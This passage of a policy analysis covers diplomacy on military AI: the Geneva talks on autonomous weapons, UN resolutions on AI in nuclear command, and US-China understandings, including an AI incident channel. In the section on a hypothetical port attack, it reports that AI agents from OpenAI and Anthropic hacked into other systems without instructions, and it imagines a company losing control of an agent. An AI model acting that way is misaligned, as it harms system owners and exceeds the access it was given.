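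The "framework protocol" puzzled people at the conference, because the CCW is already a framework for protocols. It would still have been a treaty, but if it only codified existing law, it would have added no new obligations. A draft Reuters saw on Friday asked states to "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures", according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). That wording allowed for new rules but did not make them the main task.

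The mixed instrument was a more serious compromise that originated in Europe. Switzerland had said in September that it wanted a binding instrument but was open to one that combined legally and politically binding elements. States could, for instance, make the ban on uncontrollable weapons binding and leave testing to a voluntary annex. The presumption of a protocol would have made a treaty the default and required opponents to argue for something weaker, but drafters deleted it, so supporters had to make the case for a treaty again.

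By 2:00 the draft no longer specified whether any part of the instrument would be legally binding. It still described what the instrument would contain and referred to negotiations. Russia reportedly objected to both, and its head of delegation was said to lack instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. By 3:30 the draft no longer mentioned negotiations or the instrument's contents, and the conference adopted the text shortly before 5:00.

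If the pro-treaty states had refused, the expert group might have had no mandate at all. Brazil was one of the seven states that had pushed hardest for a treaty, but its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said on Friday, "We cannot leave the table with empty hands." Russia was able to wait because it could accept a failure that Brazil plainly thought it could not.

### What the conference adopted

The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument. States will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only when the drafting ends, according to a description of the draft final document by Jurist, a legal news service.

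Reports of the outcome differ sharply. The Guardian wrote of a collapse, which is accurate for the mandate to negotiate a treaty, but the conference itself ended in agreement. Switzerland's foreign ministry called the result "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced by Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The Russian state agency Sputnik reported that the parties had agreed to draft an instrument regulating the weapons within two years. This is also accurate, but readers could easily mistake it for a decision to make binding rules. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the Associated Press described an agreement to extend discussions, but this understates a mandate to write a text.

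Over five years, the parties have asked the group for more with each new mandate. In 2021 they asked it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "elements of an instrument", and now they want the complete text of one. Each mandate has left open whether the result would be legally binding.

The loss of the word "protocol" from the CCW group's mandate may have mattered more than the fight over "negotiate". The mandate for the cybercrime convention said only "elaborate", but it named a convention as the product, and the negotiators produced a binding treaty. The CCW group's mandate does not name a treaty as the product.

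The parties deleted "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate, which also leaves the content open but does not rule out the two tiers. According to Sputnik, Thöni said further work would establish which weapons humanitarian law prohibits and which ones states may regulate. Supporters of the two tiers can quote him, though an opponent can reply by pointing to the deletion.

Russia gets most of the blame for the last changes, and Løvold's timeline supports that. The United States' role is less visible but may have been as important. In September it asked for a multi-year mandate, more work on how existing law applies, and voluntary exchanges to inform "the elaboration of an instrument". The final text is close to that request. Russia wanted the expert group to "remain a forum for discussions", so it accepted slightly more than it had asked for.

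The outcome was predictable. After an expert session in 2025, the British campaign group Article 36, named after the rule on weapons reviews, had warned in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* that Russia, the United States or others might block negotiations or insist on negotiating something other than a legal instrument.

### The case against a treaty, and the case for one

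Russia argues that humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons with AI, and says it has seen no convincing case for further restrictions. It accepts that people must control the weapons, but wants each state to choose how. It also says that autonomous weapons can reduce harm. A sensor may well recognise a tank more reliably than a frightened young soldier can, and a broad ban would remove that benefit. This is a reason to draw the ban carefully, but not to let every state decide for itself what counts as control.

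The United States makes a more technical argument, that experts still have to work out how the existing rules apply to these weapons and when a state should review a system after modifying it. It proposed more meeting days and subgroups for specific problems. The argument is reasonable, since states that cannot agree on what the law requires of a retrained drone would struggle to write a treaty provision on it. But the December draft contained a provision on reviewing modified weapons, so the group had some wording to work from. The United States also generally prefers to leave controls to individual states, so more technical work would not necessarily win its support for a treaty.

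Austria replies that another round of discussion "will not solve any outstanding issues" and that states settle their differences only when working towards a concrete result. The past few years partly support this, as the group wrote far more once it had a text and a deadline. But some governments also used the deadline to get parts of the text cut.

The better argument for new law is that a commander may not know what an autonomous weapon will attack. Humanitarian law relies on the judgement of the people who plan an attack, but someone who launches an autonomous drone approves only a search. The software picks the target later, perhaps after a refugee convoy has entered the area. Users will probably not know "who or what will be struck, or when and where", according to ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Existing law forbids unlawful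 attacks but does not specify how large the search area may be, or how long the drone may fly before a person must check again. Lawyers in two armies could apply the same law in good faith and set very different limits on flight time, such as two minutes in one army and two days in the other.

Other governments fall between these positions:

- **China** supports the development of rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. It has not used its influence visibly for or against a treaty, and the consensus rule allows it to let Russia and the United States do the objecting.
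- **India** wanted more time for discussion. It says that states "inhabit different security realities" and that rules should not stigmatise technology or impede research. A country with armed neighbours that are also building such weapons has a serious reason for caution, but the same neighbours are a reason to want common limits.
- **Israel** opposed binding rules and a timetable for them, alongside Russia and the United States.
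- **The Europeans** are divided. Austria, Belgium and Ireland wanted a protocol within a year. France, Germany and Italy joined the Irish-led call, though France told the preparatory meeting that it would accept whatever mandate could win consensus. Britain did not join, and asked in September for a way forward with "broad support".
- **South Africa** wanted a clear negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks elsewhere. South Korea, which did not ask for a treaty, gave the same warning.

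Support for a treaty has grown. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) covers the September 2025 session, where 42 states declared the draft ready for negotiation. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour, 70 of them parties to the CCW. During the Review Conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98, but that figure includes states that were only "open to" negotiating, so it does not mean that 98 governments were ready to sign.

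### Ways around the veto

Supporters of a treaty have at least three routes if the CCW produces nothing binding.

The first route stays inside the convention. Under Article 8, any party can propose a new protocol, and the UN must call a conference on it if a majority of at least eighteen parties agrees. Panama mentioned this option in September. Supporters may already have a majority, since 70 of the 128 parties favour negotiations. No single state could then stop the talks from starting. But the conference would have to adopt the protocol the way states adopted the convention, which was by consensus, so one state could probably still block it.

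The second is the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 to 3. Neither resolution started negotiations. In resolution 80/57, from 2025, the Assembly called on the CCW parties to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiations", which left the next step to the Geneva talks. The Assembly could instead open negotiations itself, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Secretary-General Guterres has pointed to the Assembly's wide membership and remit, according to *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant, and should be banned*, an article on his 2024 report. He and the president of the Red Cross asked states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026, a deadline states will now miss.

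The third is a separate conference for states that want a treaty, on the model of the landmine ban. In 1996 the CCW parties tightened their protocol on mines but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to write a ban outside the CCW, and they finished the Ottawa Treaty the next year. States used a similar process for cluster munitions in 2008. The mine protocol and the mine ban both still exist, and CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots* suggests that rules on autonomous weapons are following a similar path.

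Both routes outside the CCW need governments to pursue them, and Bode and colleagues (2023) argued that progress would depend on whether a state or group of states was ready to lead. The obvious candidates are the seven that proposed the one-year deadline (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama). They would have to persuade states such as South Africa, which want a treaty but regard leaving the CCW as a mistake.

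### Wide support or the main military powers

A treaty outside the CCW would almost certainly start without the United States, Russia and Israel, and probably without China and India. Its members might still ban drones that hunt people, stop their companies from making parts for them, and refuse to take part in operations that use them. The treaty might also influence countries that don't join. Anti-personnel mines were once an ordinary weapon, but the Ottawa Treaty helped make many governments embarrassed to own them, including some that never joined.

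Autonomous weapons are harder to stigmatise than mines, which are recognisable wherever they are found. Two identical-looking drones may differ only in a software setting that determines whether a person approves the strike. An inspector could not see the difference, and a government could change the setting within hours. A treaty would therefore depend on records, tests and access to software, which members would be reluctant to provide even to one another.

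Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have withdrawn from the Ottawa Treaty on anti-personnel mines because they fear Russia, which never joined it. A ban on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure from the start. New Zealand could keep such a promise with little risk to its security, but Estonia would be giving up a weapon that its most likely enemy could still use.

A CCW text would include that enemy, at least on paper. Judging by the final elements, Russia and the United States will accept mainly existing law with advice on how to apply it, and neither has agreed to give up a weapon that it could lawfully use now. Such a text would still have some value. If every major army accepted that somebody must be able to predict and limit what an autonomous weapon does, a government that released uncontrollable drones could not easily claim that the standard was unclear.

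States can pursue both routes, since the landmine protocol and the Ottawa Treaty show that a modest text and a stricter one can coexist. Supporters could take part in the drafting in 2027 and 2028 while preparing a conference elsewhere, and they may do better in Geneva if the preparation is visible. Russia told the other parties in September that discussing these weapons in another forum would be "counterproductive", which, if sincere, means it has something to lose from a process it cannot veto.

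## The General Assembly resolutions on military AI and nuclear command

Russia dislikes other forums, and it has a clear reason to dislike the UN General Assembly, where it has one vote and no veto. Since 2024 the Assembly has adopted two kinds of resolution on military AI over Russian opposition. One covers military AI in general and has wide support. The other covers AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons, and no nuclear power is known to have voted for it.

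Draft resolutions go to the First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament each autumn, and then to the full Assembly. The 2025 figures below come from the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79/239 on military AI, 24 December 2024 | 159 | 2 | 5 | North Korea, Russia |
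| 80/58 on military AI, 1 December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 80/23 on AI in nuclear command, 1 December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |

### The Dutch and South Korean resolutions

The Netherlands and South Korea, hosts of the first two REAIM summits, brought military AI to the UN General Assembly in 2024. In resolution 79/239, *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024), members affirmed that international law applies to "matters governed by it" throughout the life cycle of military AI. That life cycle includes design, which states later cut from the Geneva text on autonomous weapons. But the quoted qualifier makes the affirmation nearly circular, so a government can accept it and still argue that no rule governs how its engineers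 design software.

In practice, the Assembly used the resolution to ask the Secretary-General to collect states' views, mainly on uses of AI other than autonomous weapons, which it left to the Geneva talks. Far fewer states replied than the 159 that had voted for the resolution. The UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025) summarises states' replies "without prejudice to their individual positions", so no state is committed to anything in the summary. It also lists the rules that states and others have proposed. A diplomat from a small country can therefore find in one place, for the first time, what China, Russia and Argentina each say about the dangers.

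The two sponsors introduced another text in 2025, which already had 63 co-sponsors. The Kingdom of the Netherlands argued in *UNGA 1C80* that AI can protect civilians and prevent wars "in the right hands" and do the opposite in the wrong ones. This is a weaker version of shared risk than the one in the Secretary-General's report, because a targeting program that malfunctions in fog is dangerous no matter who uses it.

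Resolution 80/58 provided for a three-day meeting in Geneva in 2026 for states to discuss the Secretary-General's conclusions, the proposed rules and possible next steps. The United States had voted for the 2024 resolution but opposed this one. It told the committee that the text risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards a global governance regime, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

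The three-day meeting has no power to make decisions and is far from a governance regime, but the American worry has some basis. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons also began with informal meetings, and twelve years later states are drafting an instrument there. In the Assembly, only four states voted against the paragraph that set up the meeting, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*. China had stayed out of the last two REAIM texts but neither opposed the resolution nor abstained on it, which fits its preference for handling AI at the United Nations.

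### Three days in Geneva

The meeting took place from 15 to 17 June 2026 and was the first of its kind under UN auspices. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the United States did not attend. Participants heard about American practice, including the Maven Smart System, which US forces had used to help identify targets in Iran during the American and Israeli airstrikes of February to April 2026. The US absence mattered because no American representative was there to explain how officers had checked the system's proposals.

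Many participants warned that faster combat decisions raise the risk of unintended escalation and civilian deaths. Proposed responses ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia was "adamantly opposed" to anything binding, according to Klare. Participants largely agreed only that more consultations would be useful.

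South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, asked states to use the following months to prepare proposals for the Assembly's autumn session, and UNODA had to write a factual summary of the exchanges for that session. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), from a Geneva security policy centre, says there is a chance to bring the scattered discussions on military AI into one permanent forum, but predicts that the great powers' reluctance will make this difficult. A permanent forum would spare small states from following REAIM, the Geneva talks and several other processes at once. But the same disagreements could continue there, as they did in the UN cyber talks.

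### How a false alarm could reach a president

Nuclear command, control and communications systems are the satellites, radars, computers, staff and secure links through which a government detects an attack, decides how to respond and sends orders to its forces. AI could contribute to a nuclear war without ever controlling a missile. Suppose a country uses it at three points in the chain:

1. A satellite picks up a patch of heat, which is really sunlight reflected from high clouds. Warning software classifies it as several missile launches. Its developers had to train it largely on simulations, since nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear attack.
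2. A second program merges the satellite data with radar and intelligence reports. It treats the lack of a radar track as a gap in coverage and shows the duty officers an attack with "high confidence".
3. A decision-support program works out which of the country's own missiles the attack would destroy, and displays the minutes left to launch them.
4. The officers brief the president, who has to decide before the time on the display runs out.

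Something close to the first step happened in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. He could reason that way because he saw the number of missiles, and an officer who sees only a confidence score has less reason to doubt an alarm.

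Even highly accurate warning software can produce far more false alarms than real ones, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the software checks its sensors every minute and wrongly reports an attack once in a million checks. It makes about 526,000 checks a year, so it produces a false alarm roughly every two years. If the chance of a real attack is one in a thousand each year, and the software never misses one, there will be more than 500 false alarms for every real one. An officer who has heard that the software is right 999,999 times in a million may well wrongly believe that an attack is almost certain when the software reports one.

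AI could also reduce the time available for a decision. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a submarine close to the coast can strike much sooner. If software delivers an assessment in ten seconds that used to take analysts four minutes, the government can give the president the extra time or plan for a faster launch. A rival that sees it can launch faster may shorten its own procedures for fear of losing its missiles on the ground. The effect of AI on decision time therefore depends on how governments use the minutes it saves, and a frightened government may not use them to deliberate.

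### Why a human decision does not remove the danger

In this example a person makes the final decision, but the false alarm still gets through because the president cannot inspect the clouds himself. Everything he knows about the attack has passed through software, including the estimate of how long he has to decide.

The officers in between may not correct the mistake either. People tend to trust a machine that has usually been right, which psychologists call automation bias. Officers also have an incentive to pass warnings on, because dismissing a real attack may lose the country's missiles, while they can hope that somebody higher up will catch a false alarm. A second source helps only if it is independent. If one model interprets both the satellite and the radar data, the same error may produce both warnings.

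Human control over the final launch decision prevents software from launching a missile by itself. But to reduce the danger of a false alarm, a government would need controls earlier in the process. It could let officers see the raw sensor data, keep one warning channel free of AI, and train staff on false alarms as well as real attacks. These measures are much harder for outsiders to describe or check than a promise that a person will decide.

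### What the Assembly asked for

Mexico led the work on the nuclear resolution and began consultations in July 2025. The first sponsors also included Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, according to the United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Other governments once tested nuclear weapons in what are now Kazakhstan and Kiribati.

The adopted text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), describes much of the danger in its preamble. Members were concerned about distorted information, shorter response times, intrusion, and "hallucinations", meaning outputs that an AI system makes up. They then took four steps:

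- They demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons.
- They urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming this and putting it into practice, including that AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. These states should also tell relevant forums about their measures, voluntarily and without harming national security.
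- They stressed an urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures.
- They put the subject on the agenda for autumn 2026.

"Demands" is about as strong a verb as the Assembly uses, but it creates no legal duty. Mexico also stressed that the text would cost nothing and set up no new process. Egypt voted in favour but regretted how much of the earlier ambition on disarmament had been lost. It complained that the nuclear powers had "elected to turn their back" despite the concessions, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript.

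Six of the nine states with nuclear weapons voted against the resolution in the Assembly: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that all nuclear weapons states either opposed it or abstained, so China must have abstained. India and Pakistan probably did too, though "nuclear weapons states" sometimes means only the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. Most or all of the states that voted in favour therefore have no nuclear command systems of their own.

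### Promising human control and voting against it

Britain, France and the United States explained their votes together. Their only stated objection was that the text did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, according to France's *Explanation of vote* (2025). They also repeated their commitment to human control over nuclear decisions.

The objection has some merit. The benefits mentioned in the preamble concern disarmament, such as using AI to verify that a state has dismantled its warheads. The preamble does not consider that AI might make a warning system safer by spotting a faulty sensor. But Switzerland and Australia made similar complaints and still voted for the resolution, while Japan abstained, citing the balance of risks and opportunities. A lack of balance can explain an abstention, but it is a weak reason on its own for voting against the resolution.

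A better explanation may be that the resolution covers more than the promises do.

| Text | What people must control |
|---|---|
| Joint affirmation by China and the United States, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| British, French and American commitment | All actions critical to informing and executing that decision |
| Resolution 80/23 | Command, control and communications systems as a whole |

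A program might sort satellite signals and delete faint ones as noise before any officer sees them. The Chinese and American affirmation would not cover this program, because a president would still make the decision to use nuclear weapons. The three allies could argue over whether the deletion is "critical" to informing the president. Under the resolution, people should control and oversee the program itself.

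Publishing a policy also carries a security risk, because if a government explained which sensors feed its software and who checks the results, a rival could learn which sensors to deceive. The resolution allows for this with its exception for national security, but the three states may have expected the requests to become more specific each year.

The three governments may also have voted against the AI resolution for legal reasons, since votes against a resolution weaken it as evidence of customary law. In the same statement, they denied that the treaty banning nuclear weapons contributes to customary law in any way. They did not make that argument about the AI resolution, so this motive is only a guess, but voting against it does protect them from a claim that customary law requires human control.

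Russia gave fuller reasons, recorded in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). It called the resolution premature because states have not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means. It also objected to separating nuclear command from strategic stability, the wider balance that gives nuclear powers no reason to strike first. It wanted those powers to lead any discussion.

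Some of this criticism is fair. Software that helped a navy find its enemy's missile submarines might destabilise the nuclear balance more than software in a command centre, and the resolution would not cover it. Switzerland agreed that the text did not address what human control means for nuclear weapons. But the lack of definitions is also a reason to discuss them. The preamble cites promises of human control from all of the five recognised nuclear powers except Russia. If only nuclear powers take part in the discussion, the other countries that a nuclear war would devastate have no say.

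Switzerland's narrower criticism was that the preamble could imply that an AI error might directly cause a nuclear incident, and that it confused ordinary computer faults with dangers specific to AI. Switzerland is right that an AI error would usually contribute indirectly, by leading officers and a president to believe something false. The nuclear powers' promises do least to prevent this kind of indirect harm. Israel and North Korea are not on Reaching Critical Will's list of states that explained their votes on the text.

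### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In the resolution, members referred the subject to forums including meetings of the parties to "relevant treaties". The obvious one is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which allows five states to keep nuclear weapons for now but requires them to negotiate on disarmament, and bars all other parties from having them. The parties hold a review conference about every five years. Britain, France and the United States set out their commitment on human control in a paper for the 2022 conference.

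An advantage of a review conference over the Assembly is that the five recognised nuclear powers take part as parties with a legal duty to pursue disarmament. If all five accepted a sentence on human control in a final document, that sentence would carry more political weight than a resolution that none of them supported. But the conference adopts its final document by consensus, and the 2015 and 2022 conferences failed to produce one because of disputes unrelated to AI. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, so the text would not cover four of the nine nuclear arsenals.

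In October 2025 the three allies told the First Committee that they wanted the 2026 review conference to succeed, but they did not offer in that statement to write their promise into its outcome. Many states without nuclear weapons are also cautious, because they worry that talk of safer nuclear weapons will replace talk of getting rid of them. To reassure them, resolution 80/23 affirms that reducing nuclear risks is no substitute for disarmament.

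### What a majority can achieve

The Assembly can put a subject on the agenda against the wishes of the states most concerned. The paragraph that scheduled another discussion of nuclear command for 2026 passed by 104 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, a single state could have blocked such a paragraph.

The resolution can also reveal governments' positions. The joint explanation of vote showed that the Trump administration still held to its predecessor's commitment on human control of nuclear weapons, although it had begun to oppose international texts on military AI. RSIS sees the resolution mainly as a platform for this kind of dialogue.

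The Assembly cannot make any state take part in the dialogue, as the United States' absence in June 2026 showed. It also cannot inspect command centres, so even if a government published a perfect policy on human control, other states would not know whether its warning software deletes faint signals before an officer sees them. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, describes the resolution as a cautious step towards reducing risk, limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

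States could make some progress without inspections by defining what human control requires at each stage, from the sensor to the launch order. They might agree, for example, to keep one warning channel free of AI. Each government could adopt such rules for its own safety, whatever its rivals did, without revealing where its sensors are. The rules would also supply the definitions that Russia says are missing.

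## The United States and China

US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, a year before the General Assembly voted on nuclear command. Both governments then reported that the two leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The leaders also wanted their countries to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

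The United States and China signed no joint document in Lima, but each government included the sentence on nuclear weapons in its own account of the meeting, in nearly the same words, so each can quote it back to the other. China had declined to back the REAIM text in Seoul two months earlier, mainly because of its line on nuclear weapons. The Lima sentence was easier to accept because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the software that informs that decision.

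The United States and China held only one round of official talks on AI under Biden, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology.

Neither the United States nor China joined the REAIM text of February 2026, but later that year they reached several bilateral understandings. These are harder to state precisely than the Lima sentence, because the two governments describe them differently.

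### From Beijing to Washington

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. He and Xi discussed guardrails for AI but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). Both governments said the visit had produced "strategic stability", but *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) finds that they meant different things by this. The White House presented a set of practical deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine for the whole relationship. An assessment from Fudan University (2026) is more hopeful and credits the visit with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks. That seems fair, since talks did follow.

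By July the two governments were planning an official AI dialogue. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators took the American interest as a sign that Washington feared losing its lead. In September, just before Xi's visit to Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. China's commerce ministry then announced that the countries had held their first dialogue on AI, although they had already held a round of talks in Geneva. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

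The Washington summit ran from 23 to 25 September. The two sides agreed to continue the dialogue, to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces. China's foreign ministry added that the two countries would sign a memorandum on the military communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

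ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts on the dialogue and the channel, which match closely except for two small differences. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government expected it "in November 2026". The White House also wrote of "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's name for all AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text still has "AI". This could cause confusion, because most people use "superintelligence" to mean machines far more capable than humans, and a channel only for incidents with those machines would cover much less.

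### What the dialogue and the channel consist of

The November round of the dialogue may not have taken place. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported a speech in which Bessent spoke of the dialogue as established, but the article does not mention a new meeting. Neither government appears to have announced one by early December. Officials may have met quietly, or they may count Trump and Xi's conversation about AI on 19 November as the November round.

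The channel is almost as unclear. Bessent said it was meant to let either side promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents, but more than six weeks after the summit he said the two countries were still setting it up. Neither government seems to have published who would answer a message, at what hours, or how soon. Berkowitz points out that it is also unclear which incidents are serious enough to report and what each side would tell the other.

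The UN's directory of contact points is much further along. It has been running since 2024 and covers any cyber incident, whether or not AI is involved. A bilateral channel could still help if the two governments actually hold their dialogue, because a message about a runaway AI system would then go straight to people who had discussed such systems with each other.

The White House and the Chinese government have assigned the AI talks to Bessent and He, who also handle trade and don't command any forces. The planned military memorandum is separate. If an AI system caused an incident at sea, an American admiral might speak to China through a military channel while the Treasury used its own, and the two could easily give different answers.

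### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that an agreement on military AI was among the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him describing it in three ways:

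- humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These are three different rules. Suppose an admiral orders 200 armed drone boats to enforce a blockade for a month, and software then chooses which ships to fire on. The order breaks the first rule, which requires a person to take part in every decision to fire. It breaks the second only if firing on one ship is a "major" action. It satisfies the third, because a human launched the operation.

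Neither government has said what "major" means, and a small action can be as dangerous as a large one. A drone boat that sank a single coastguard cutter near Taiwan could start a war. "Involved" is also vague, because it covers an officer who approves forty targets an hour without looking at them.

The Chinese account contains none of this. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's own view and does not mention military AI. In a longer account from Xinhua's Korean service, Trump names super intelligence, farm goods and energy as areas for cooperation, but that account does not mention weapons either. Xi had already used almost the same words about human control at the White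 House in September, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

Some news reports said the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. The phrase comes from Trump, who used it to describe their conversation in an NBC interview on the day of the meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He said both leaders thought it good to have at least that much, and that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. There is no sign that the phrase comes from an agreed document.

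| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use them | The same |
| Dialogue, September 2026 | Next exchange "by November", on SI | Next exchange "in November", on AI |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| Military AI, November 2026 | Bessent: no autonomy in "major military actions" | Nothing specific; Xi wants all AI under human control |
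| Guardrails, November 2026 | Trump: at least "minimum guardrails", undefined | Xi: closer coordination against safety risks |

The gap in the accounts does not show that Bessent made up the agreement. Xi's phrase, taken literally, covers weapons, and Chinese officials may have preferred not to publicise a conversation about their armed forces. But they did publicise the Lima sentence, even though it concerned nuclear weapons, the most sensitive kind. The two governments do not appear to have released a joint text on military AI. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

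The Shenzhen understanding is therefore among the weakest kinds of international commitment in legal terms. States can make binding oral agreements if they intend to, but a finance minister's summary on television is weak evidence that the two presidents intended to. China could deny that it had agreed to anything beyond Xi's general remark, and the United States would have no document to prove otherwise.

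The timing is another reason not to read much into it. That same week, the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons reached their decision about a treaty, and neither government pushed for one. If both presidents wanted a rule that AI must not act alone in major military actions, those talks were an obvious place for their diplomats to propose it.

### A port at a standstill

The incident channel has more practical potential. Suppose an AI agent gets into the scheduling software at the Chinese port of Ningbo and reassigns containers. Lorries arrive at the wrong bays, the cranes stop, and by evening thirty ships are waiting offshore. Chinese investigators trace the traffic to rented servers in Virginia. The agent's operator could be an American military unit, or a criminal gang that chose American servers because they were cheap.

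An American company could also lose control of an AI agent. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their agents hacked into other systems without instructions to do so, according to *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

China could use the channel to send the servers' addresses and the time of the attack, and to ask what the United States knew. American officials could then call the hosting company and the main AI developers. If one of the developers had lost control of an agent, the officials could tell China which model it was, when the company had shut it down and what else it had accessed, so that Chinese technicians knew where to look. If the company had reported the loss early enough, the United States could have warned China before the cranes stopped.

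As in the hospital case, even a short denial would help, because it would give Chinese leaders a reason to wait before retaliating against an American port.

Chinese officials would still have to decide whether to believe an American denial, since an American unit that had carried out the attack would send the same one. To convince them, the United States would have to hand over logs, which might reveal how it monitors its own companies or expose a flaw that American ports haven't repaired yet. China would have a similar problem, since American intelligence would learn how Chinese port software works from a full description of the break-in.

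The American officials might also not know the answer. They can pass on only what a company has noticed and told them. A company that fears lawsuits may want its lawyers to review an incident before reporting it, and an agent can do damage during that delay.

The channel also would not settle who pays the shipping lines or whether the United States is responsible for a company's mistake. A state is generally not responsible for what private firms do unless it directs them or fails in a duty of its own, and governments disagree about how far any such duty extends in cyberspace. China might consider the American government negligent for allowing the test.

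If the port were Los Angeles, the same questions would arise in reverse. Chinese developers also release many of their best models for anyone to download, so an attacker's use of a Chinese model would be very little help in locating the attacker. Bessent has already spoken of "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks. An American official in a hurry could accuse Beijing because the model was Chinese, and a quick exchange through the channel might prevent that.

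Governments might not report some serious events through the channel because the events don't look like incidents. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in cryptographic algorithms might not count as incidents, even though Chinese banks may depend on those algorithms. A channel for incidents already under way is much easier to agree on than one for discoveries, because a government can benefit from keeping a discovery secret.

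### The rivalry of the same weeks

Neither government let these talks slow the competition. On 8 September, about two weeks before the Washington summit, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported that the six included DeepSeek and Alibaba. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Chinese officials have reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

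On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new limits also cover chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said the most advanced chip China could still buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, which he called second-tier. In the interview where he announced the understanding on military AI, he also said American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against Chinese models.

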